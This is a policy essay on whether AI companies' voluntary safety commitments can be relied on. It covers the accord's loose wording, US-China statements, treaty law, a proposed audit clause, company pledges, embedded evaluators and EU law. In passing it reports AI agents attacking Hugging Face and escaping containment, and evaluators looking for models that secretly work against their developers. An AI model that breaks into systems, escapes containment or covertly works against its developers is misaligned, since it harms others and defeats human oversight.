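The phrase "as intended" is perhaps a bigger weakness than any of these. Under the third layer, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a company with modest controls that work as designed would pass. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

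Even the word "and" could change which companies an agreement covers. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a sentence about every company that is "training and deploying frontier models". Read literally, this might not cover a company that trained such a model and used it only internally. The signatories probably didn't mean to exclude that company, but its lawyer would certainly argue for the literal reading.

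According to the National Law Review, the accord creates no legal requirement, sets no penalties for companies that ignore it and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It is therefore an assurance, although its subtitle calls it a commitment.

Even before translation, accounts of the accord disagree about what it requires, and press and think-tank accounts often make it sound stronger than it is. Republic World describes the document as "requiring" companies to work with an outside auditor, and the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* says they "must". The National Law Review uses "should". Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, says the companies agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to embed evaluators, but the accord's third layer asks a company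 only to "partner with" an auditor or evaluator, which might mean one visit a year.

### Is the accord a step towards law?

The critics mostly object that the companies have promised to supervise themselves. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor quoted in Nautilus, calls the accord "deeply unimpressive" because it lets companies define safety on their own terms and specifies no consequences for breaches. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the AI industry, points out that it does not mention slowing down, which several of the companies' leaders had called for two weeks earlier. The former CFIUS negotiator adds that it leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged.

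The accord's defenders see it as a beginning. The signatories write that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The National Law Review says the accord may matter more as a model for regulation than as regulation, since Congress could turn the four layers into requirements and let regulators set standards for the auditors. The Cato Institute likes the accord's flexibility and calls it a "valuable building block". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a significant positive step.

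An agreement may also have consequences that its text doesn't state. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. A company that publicly promises something and doesn't do it may be deceiving its customers. The Cato Institute uses the same argument to claim that the government has "carved out a method to secure enforcement".

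That claim seems too strong, because vague wording weakens this route as well. To show deception, the FTC would need to prove that a statement was misleading. It could probably do that if a company announced that it had an external auditor but had none. It would have a much harder time showing that a company's controls were not "robust", and the Cato Institute itself asks which agency or document would define that word. The FTC also chooses its own cases, so a company that had held back because it trusted the accord could not count on the FTC to act against a rival.

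Vagueness can hurt the companies too. The Cato Institute warns that a government with no stated limits on its powers could punish a company with little justification. It asks whether a positive audit would protect a company from legal action. The accord doesn't settle this, so a company could follow all four layers and still not know whether it could be prosecuted.

### One summit, two statements

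Translation creates further problems, as the summit between President Trump and President Xi in Washington that same month shows. Each government published its own account of what they had agreed about AI. The American account is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the relevant lines. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* summarises the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement, which has little detail. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) gives the Chinese side's name for the talks.

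| Subject | American fact sheet | Chinese statement, as reported in English |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To discuss risks and benefits |
| Incidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication mechanism for AI-related incidents |

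The two dates differ slightly. The Chinese wording, "in November", means between the 1st and the 30th. The American wording, "by November", could mean before the month begins or before it ends. A meeting on 20 October would satisfy the American wording but not the Chinese, while a meeting on 20 November would satisfy the Chinese wording and one reading of the American. The Korea Times suggests that the White House had in mind the leaders' expected meeting in November, when China hosts the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The difference probably won't matter in this case, but it could matter a good deal in a deadline for shutting down a data centre.

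According to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also uses the new name for the talks. Trump says he prefers it because "artificial" means fake. But in the English version of Xi's White House remarks in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), he said the aim of AI development should be that "AI is always under human control". Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new term, according to a Reuters report on the summit. A government can value another's choice of word without adopting it, so no Chinese statement in these reports confirms the White House's claim that both leaders agreed on the term.

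Trump's reason for the change also makes less sense in Chinese. The usual term for AI is *rengong zhineng*, and *rengong* means roughly "man-made", which suggests fakery much less than "artificial" does. The obvious translation of "super intelligence" is *chaoji zhineng*, the title of the Chinese edition of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that greatly surpass human intelligence. Most experts say no such machines exist yet, so a word-for-word Chinese translation of the American fact sheet would describe talks about a future technology.

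American officials don't have a settled definition either. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, an executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows, and calls for a proposed federal definition within 60 days. That deadline is 28 November, quite possibly after the next exchange with China.

The definition of "super intelligence" could decide which incidents the channel covers. Suppose a group of AI agents breaks into a Chinese company's servers from an American data centre, much as OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face this summer. This is an SI incident if "super intelligence" is simply a new name for AI, but not if the term covers only systems that surpass humans at everything. Under the narrower definition, no incident so far would have qualified. In the reported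 wording, neither government promises to report incidents or sets a time limit for doing so.

For now, these differences do little harm, because neither side has accepted a limit on its AI. Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not open up American AI to China. Two governments can exchange views while using different names for the subject, but they would need shared terms to count training runs safely.

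### How treaty law resolves differences

Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) set out rules for interpreting international agreements. China is a party to the convention. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

Under the general rule in Article 31, an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith, gives its words their ordinary meaning in context, and takes account of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble, any annexes, and related agreements the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The interpreter also considers what the parties have agreed or done since. If both sides to an AI treaty reported only the models they released to the public, and neither objected for several years, a tribunal might conclude that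 "model" did not include those used internally. A word has a special meaning only if the parties intended it. An American official who argued that "super intelligence" meant every kind of AI would have to show that China had understood it that way too.

Article 32 allows the interpreter to look at the negotiating record and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. This evidence can confirm a meaning, but it can determine the meaning only if interpretation under Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a result that is plainly absurd or unreasonable. Negotiators make records such as the American statement in 1994 that "guarantee" in Russian and Ukrainian was to mean "assurance" in case the meaning is later disputed.

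Article 33 covers treaties in more than one language. If the parties have authenticated several versions (accepted them as authoritative), each has equal authority unless the treaty says, or the parties agree, that one prevails. An official translation they have not authenticated is not an authentic text. The interpreter presumes that the terms mean the same in every authentic text. If a difference remains after the interpreter applies Articles 31 and 32, and no version prevails, the interpreter adopts "the meaning which best reconciles the texts", considering the treaty's object and purpose.

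A death penalty case shows how much can depend on wording and translation. In March 1999 Arizona was about to execute Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. American officials had not told him of his right to help from his consulate. Germany went to the International Court of Justice, which issued an interim order that the United States should do everything it could to delay the execution. Arizona executed him the same day.

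The two countries then disputed whether such orders were binding. In English, the court's statute lets it "indicate" measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds like advice. The equally authentic French version has *doivent être prises*, or "must be taken". The court considered the purpose of interim orders, which is to protect the parties' rights until it can decide the case, and ruled in 2001 that they were binding. So even "ought" can create a duty when another authentic text and the treaty's purpose support it. But the ruling came two years after LaGrand's execution. A state that had stopped training AI models while waiting for a court to interpret a treaty could face a similar delay.

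These rules would have helped if the two summit statements had been authentic versions of one treaty. The easiest way to reconcile "by November" with "in November" is to read both as calling for an exchange between 1 and 30 November. The presumption of equal meaning would favour treating "SI" and "AI" as names for the same thing, particularly because a channel for SI incidents would serve little purpose if such incidents cannot yet happen.

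But each government wrote its own statement and neither has to accept the other's, so the statements are not versions of one treaty. Even with a treaty, a rule of interpretation settles a dispute only if someone has the authority to apply it. Neither the United States nor China accepts the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction, so they would have to agree on a tribunal in advance.

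### When vagueness helps

Negotiators sometimes leave a text unclear on purpose. The best-known example between the United States and China concerns Taiwan. In the English text of the 1979 communiqué establishing diplomatic relations, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses *chengren*, which usually means "recognise" and suggests that Washington accepts the claim. The Chinese text of the 1972 communiqué had used a weaker phrase, *renshi dao*, closer to "is aware of". When senators asked about the change, American officials replied that they regarded the English text as binding.

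Both governments have lived with this difference for more than 45 years. It let them open embassies and trade without settling the question of Taiwan or adopting each other's reading. The disagreement remains and could still lead to war.

The same treatment would not work for a ceiling on AI training, because developers would have to apply the disputed word every time they planned a model. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁷ operations, and a company uses 6 × 10²⁶ for the first stage of training and the same again for a later stage in which the model learns by trial and error. The company is 40% below the limit if "training" means only the first stage, but 20% above it if the word covers both. The two governments could sign the treaty with different readings and discover this only when one accused the other of cheating. By then the side with the stricter reading might have fallen behind in AI development.

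Vagueness about technical methods is easier to defend. The National Law Review argues that a requirement to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than a rule about exactly how to build a model. That is reasonable, since a test written in 2026 may be useless by 2028. But someone still has to decide what counts as effective. Parties can leave the method open if they name who will settle it and by when. The accord leaves the standards to future meetings of the companies that would have to follow them.

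Before signing, negotiators could each list a few examples of conduct that would breach the agreement and then compare their lists. If the lists differ on a case that is likely to arise, the negotiators interpret the wording differently and need to resolve that disagreement.

### Redrafting a vague promise

The accord's third layer, on external auditors, is a good candidate for a redraft. At present, the companies believe that each of them should work with an independent auditor or evaluator, who would assess whether controls are operating as intended. A tighter version might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

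> 1. From 1 March 2027 to 28 February 2030, a Company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting every stage of training, shall submit it to an Auditor before using it outside a sealed test environment.
> 2. The Department of Commerce shall choose the Auditor within 14 days of the Company's request. The Auditor must have earned less than 5% of its income from the Company in each of the previous two years.
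> 3. Within 45 days of gaining access, the Auditor shall test the model against the Standard in Annex A and send the same report to the Company's board and the Department. The Department shall publish the result within seven days.
> 4. If a Company uses a model in breach of paragraph 1, or after the Auditor has failed it, the Department or any other Company may serve a written notice. The Company shall suspend all use outside the test environment within 48 hours of the notice, until the Auditor passes the model.

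The actor is now any signatory that trains a model above the threshold, including one that never sells the model. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the figure in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. A company could stop just below the threshold, and better methods may produce dangerous models with less computing power, so the parties would need to review the number regularly. A number is still much easier to apply than the word "frontier".

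The clause has a start date and an end date, and the audit must come before the model's first use outside testing. A rule that applied only before public release would not cover harm a model caused while the company's own staff were using it. The redraft would not prevent every accident, because an agent could escape containment before the audit was finished. Sanger describes a summer in which AI agents escaped the environments designed to contain them.

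The auditor tests the model against a written standard, so the check no longer depends on what the company intended. Annex A would contain that standard, and agreeing on it would take the parties most of their effort. The company doesn't choose its auditor and can't keep a bad result private. The Department of Commerce would have a lot to do under this arrangement. Mehta notes that it has an institute with technical staff, but Sanger says the institute has only a minor role in current debates.

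Suspension has an advantage over a fixed fine because the penalty grows with the money a company could make by breaking the agreement. If a model earns $10 million a day and the fine is $1 million, the company can pay and carry on, whereas suspension costs it whatever the model would have earned. A rival that has kept to the agreement can also serve the notice itself, without waiting for the government to act. That makes the promise a guarantee, provided it is in a contract or a law that a court will enforce.

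The law requires security agreements with CFIUS to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and the redraft comes much closer to meeting those requirements than the original. It is weakest on verification, because although anyone can see whether the Department has published a passing result, a rival may not know that a company is using an unaudited model. Rivals might also serve false notices, so the contract would need an arbitrator who could lift a suspension within days.

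The companies would have reason to refuse, because the audit could delay each model by 59 days (14 to choose the auditor and 45 for the tests) while developers outside the agreement faced no such wait. Some of the six companies might not have signed this version in September, and it would then have covered less of the industry. But a company deciding whether to accept the delay would at least know what its competitors had agreed to do.

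If the United States and China wanted a similar clause, they would have to replace the Department of Commerce with a body that both trusted, and define "training", "use" and "test environment" in both languages. They would also have to decide whether the English and Chinese texts were equally authentic or whether one prevailed. Translators would need little discussion to agree on the dates and the 10²⁶ threshold, but would find "robust" much more difficult.

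## Can an AI developer rely on its competitors' voluntary commitments?

No AI company has announced a contract that lets its rivals suspend its models. A developer considering slowing down therefore has to judge its competitors by their voluntary promises. Companies have made such promises since 2018 and have kept many that were easy to keep, but they have rewritten or narrowed several that would have required large sacrifices.

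### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The oldest of these promises is in the charter that OpenAI published in 2018, when it was still a non-profit research organisation. The charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of building AGI could become a race with no time for safety. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

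The clause uses the firm word "commit", but OpenAI decides whether the other project shares its values and how close that project is to success. If the rival put its own chances at 60% and OpenAI put them at 40%, OpenAI could keep competing without breaking the clause. The clause also does little for a developer that wants to delay its models to make them safer, because it helps only a project that is ahead, and delaying makes that less likely.

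*Planning for AGI and beyond* (OpenAI, 2023) listed the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to give the company the right incentives. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. In April 2026, OpenAI published a new set of principles. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) notes that they don't mention stepping aside for anyone. OpenAI says in them that it expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". The 2018 charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so a competitor could not tell from the two documents whether the old clause still applied.

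### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration, none of which requires a company to slow down. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses, to share information about risks, to protect model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and to report publicly on what their models can do.

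Some of the wording, such as "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", is so loose that it could mean almost anything. The July text also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it would not have applied to a company's next model if that model only matched the leading ones. For the September signatories, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

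Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the commitments. They looked for evidence in what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two team members separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

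The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the September group averaged 45%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories had promised things closer to what they already did.

Performance also varied widely between commitments. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had reason to do anyway because it advertises their products. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and 11 companies published nothing that counted as evidence of protecting their model weights. The average score for protecting weights was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but with 11 scores of zero and a top score of 66.7%, the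 average cannot be higher than 20.8%.) This commitment matters to a developer considering restraint because a thief who copied a competitor's weights would not have made any of these commitments.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reports, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose its security arrangements, so a zero doesn't prove a breach. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Companies that make no images or audio got full marks for labelling them, and Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with two charities, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making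 a commitment, partly so that outsiders can judge whether future commitments change behaviour.

### Conditional commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be "intolerable", and to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would keep risks below those thresholds. If they could not reduce the risks enough, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". As written, this is a much stronger promise than anything in the White House text, because it could require a company to stop.

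The commitment is conditional, so the company doesn't have to act until a stated condition is met. For example, a company might decide that a model would be dangerous if it could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The company designs a test for that ability and runs it at intervals during training. If the model shows the ability, the company has to add safeguards, such as tighter security for the weights and filters on the model's answers. If the safeguards aren't ready, it has to hold back the model or stop training.

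This approach is attractive because companies with very different views of the risk can sign the same text. A company that thinks dangerous models are decades away expects never to have to act on its promise, while one that expects them next year gets a commitment from the sceptic that would otherwise be hard to obtain.

The weakness is that the company itself chooses the threshold, writes and runs the test, and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Under the Seoul text, companies should take advice when they set thresholds, including from their home governments where appropriate, but they still make the choice. Suppose a model is dangerous, and there is an 80% chance that the test detects this, an 80% chance that managers accept the result, and an 80% chance that they judge the safeguards honestly. The company then pauses as promised only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%),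 even though nobody has openly broken the commitment.

A company can also make its promise depend on its rivals. Since 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause in AI development, but only if several well-resourced companies in more than one country agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", on the grounds that at least one rival will always refuse.

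A company that stops alone may fall behind, so it is reasonable for it to ask others to stop too. But if two companies each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their word and continue developing AI indefinitely. They need to agree on a date and have a way to check that the other has stopped. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic accepted that a pause would require a credible way to show that companies had slowed, but gave few details.

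### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards as models' capabilities became more dangerous. If the safeguards fell behind, Anthropic would pause the training of more powerful models until they caught up. Because this promise did not depend on what anyone else did, a cautious competitor might have hoped to rely on it.

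Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy instead relies mainly on publishing safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular Risk Reports on the company's models.

Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace of AI development. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The company also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that it might need government help to achieve some of the strongest safeguards.

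Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told *Time* he understood the reasons for the change. But he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

Both sides have a point. A narrow promise that a company will keep is more useful than a broad one that it will drop under pressure, and Anthropic at least announced the change openly. But under the new condition, the pledge no longer applies when a competitor needs it most. If two companies are level, neither has to pause, because neither has a significant lead. The pledge applies only when one of them is comfortably ahead and can wait without falling behind. The original pledge lasted 29 months, and a developer that had relied on it could have done nothing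 when it ended.

The change also seems to conflict with the promise Anthropic made in Seoul. The company could probably reconcile the two by changing which risks it considers intolerable, since the Seoul text leaves that judgment to each signatory.

However, a company can behave better than it promises. Tech Trenches quotes a post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay began in the same month that Anthropic dropped its pledge. This could reassure a competitor somewhat, although the competitor could not have counted on the delay in advance.

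### Outside evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed that every leading company give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others did. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, and called their access the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

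Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He added that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call too, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. All three men supported "pacing", but they did not agree on whether anyone would train models more slowly, and only the promise of access was definite enough to check.

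Anthropic acted on it within five weeks. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman's pledge. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out Anthropic's terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of OpenAI's.

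| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees | Staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | A separate topic for each organisation |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack (the staff messaging system), and pre-approved employees only for Apollo's unsupervised discussions |
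| Publication | No company veto, and METR can publicly dispute redactions | For Apollo, redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic has come fairly close to what Amodei promised, at least with METR. Its other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs the company's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. A rival would therefore have good reason to give less weight to a clean report from Accenture than to one from METR.

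OpenAI's programme is narrower. METR will study the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models might secretly work against their developers. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

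Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she asks what sort of employee has no access to Slack and may discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

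ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has also said the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz accepts that the assessments may satisfy the accord, but not that they satisfy Altman's pledge. He seems to be right, given how little the accord's wording on auditors requires. A company that has made both a strong promise and a weak one can measure itself against the weak one.

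Outside evaluators' access also depends on whether staff feel free to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), reprinting a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Even if the company is right, remaining employees may well be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

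### What a rival can check

Competitors still have to take much about Anthropic's latest steps on trust. The company is delaying its next model by six weeks or more and testing a 14-day wait before using a newly trained frontier model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) also reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

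Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to begin, and which research counts as safety work that is exempt from the 14-day wait. The most persuasive evidence for the delay is that Anthropic mentioned it in a prospectus before selling shares to the public, where a false statement carries legal risk. For that reason, the newsletter accepts that the delay probably happened.

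METR's team could perhaps confirm the dates from inside the company. But the reported terms cover risks, incidents and safety practices, while a competitor would need information such as when a training run began, how much computing power it used and what the company is doing with the model internally. If Anthropic wanted its delay to reassure rivals, it could ask METR to publish the start date.

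### Speed, reputation and later law

The best argument for voluntary promises is that companies can make them quickly. Amodei argues in his September essay that laws take time while AI advances fast, so companies should set standards in the meantime. His case is supported by the fact that the evaluators were at work in Anthropic within weeks, though no government had required it. Companies also know their own systems better than legislators do, and can test an idea such as the 14-day wait before anyone writes it into law.

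Reputation gives AI developers some reason to keep their word. In his November essay, Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which good practices at one company put pressure on the others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Altman's quick reply in September fits this account. The criticism of OpenAI's programme does too, since it might push the company to widen access.

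But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that a company has to stay near the front to have this influence, which encourages the others to race towards more powerful AI too. A company's reputation also depends only on what people can see, and recruits and customers may not care about the promise that matters to a competitor. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and it was still able to list its shares in November.

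Voluntary promises can help bring about laws. After companies had published their safety frameworks, Anthropic asked governments around the time of the 2025 Paris summit to enforce transparency about them. It later backed state transparency bills, and Amodei has since called for compulsory outside testing and an agency that can block dangerous models, as The Decoder reports. His November proposals would also turn the 14-day experiment into a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. But voluntary promises can also give governments a reason not to legislate. President Trump has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he intends to let them keep regulating themselves.

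The main objection to relying on a voluntary promise is that the company that made it can change it alone. How much this matters depends on how long a competitor needs the promise to last. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that a rival will withdraw or weaken its promise. The promise then has about a 96% chance of surviving for six weeks, but only a 34% chance of surviving for three years. In the first version of the restraint game, a party needed to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival would show restraint. To be that sure the promise will last three years, the party would need the yearly chance of withdrawal or weakening to be below about 13%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's records give little reason to assume a figure that low.

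A developer can reasonably accept a short delay based on its competitors' promises, particularly if an evaluator like METR can confirm what they are doing, but it should not accept a ceiling for several years on that basis. Companies could make their promises more useful by agreeing to give, for example, 90 days' public notice before weakening them, so that a rival that had slowed down could resume work in time. OpenAI comes closest to this in its new principles, where it pledges to be transparent about when and how they might change. But a company can be transparent about a change without announcing it in advance, and by then a competitor may already be months behind.

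## Which AI commitments can be enforced in law?

A company can change its voluntary promises on its own, but not a statute or a treaty. Law therefore appeals to a developer that wants its rivals to keep their word. But a legal duty is of little use unless someone can enforce it. A developer that has slowed down needs to know who can act if a rival breaks its commitment, how quickly, and whether the developer itself has any say in enforcement.

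### A treaty without a penalty

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. Its parties must ensure that the development and use of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The Council of Europe (2024) treaty gives governments a lot of freedom in how they apply it to private companies. A party has to apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice and can amend the declaration at any time. The Dutch government's treaty record, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*,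 shows that Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU will apply the treaty to private companies through its AI Act. The EU decision on EU Monitor makes that Act and other EU law the only means of implementation, so the treaty should add little to what companies there already have to do.

The treaty's exclusions matter more to a developer considering restraint. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training a frontier model would mostly fall under this last exclusion. The closest the treaty comes to a limit is a duty to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that a party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or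 the rule of law, and a government can comply by considering a ban and deciding against it. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for most private sector activity to limit the treaty's effectiveness.

Each party to the Council of Europe's AI treaty must report on its measures within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, made up of the governments themselves. The conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, but these recommendations are not legally binding, according to the treaty's explanatory report. Each party must also have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, though it can choose which one. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they agree on, so no court can rule on a breach unless both sides agree. There is no penalty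 for a breach, and a party can leave on three to four months' notice.

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council, so four more signatories have to ratify, at least three of those from members. The United States and Britain signed on the first day but have not ratified, and China has not signed.

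Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points out that, under the Vienna Convention, signatories must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose before they ratify it. The article also reports that lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of binding law but so far works mainly as a statement of values. Portfolio suggests that governments hesitate to ratify partly because the conference might eventually create shared expectations about AI. Even if the treaty enters into force, a party would have no guarantee that another will keep to it.

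### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts duties directly on companies and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforce some of them. The Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest duties on these providers apply to models that may pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission of such a model, test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

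These duties became legally binding on 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

A voluntary code of practice describes how a company can meet its duties under the EU AI Act. The code's safety chapter asks signatories to write a safety framework and decide in advance what level of risk they would accept. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, which refused in 2025, has to show that its own methods are adequate. Companies that refuse to sign or later withdraw still have the same legal duties. A signatory that breaks a promise in the code can be fined only if it has also broken the Act.

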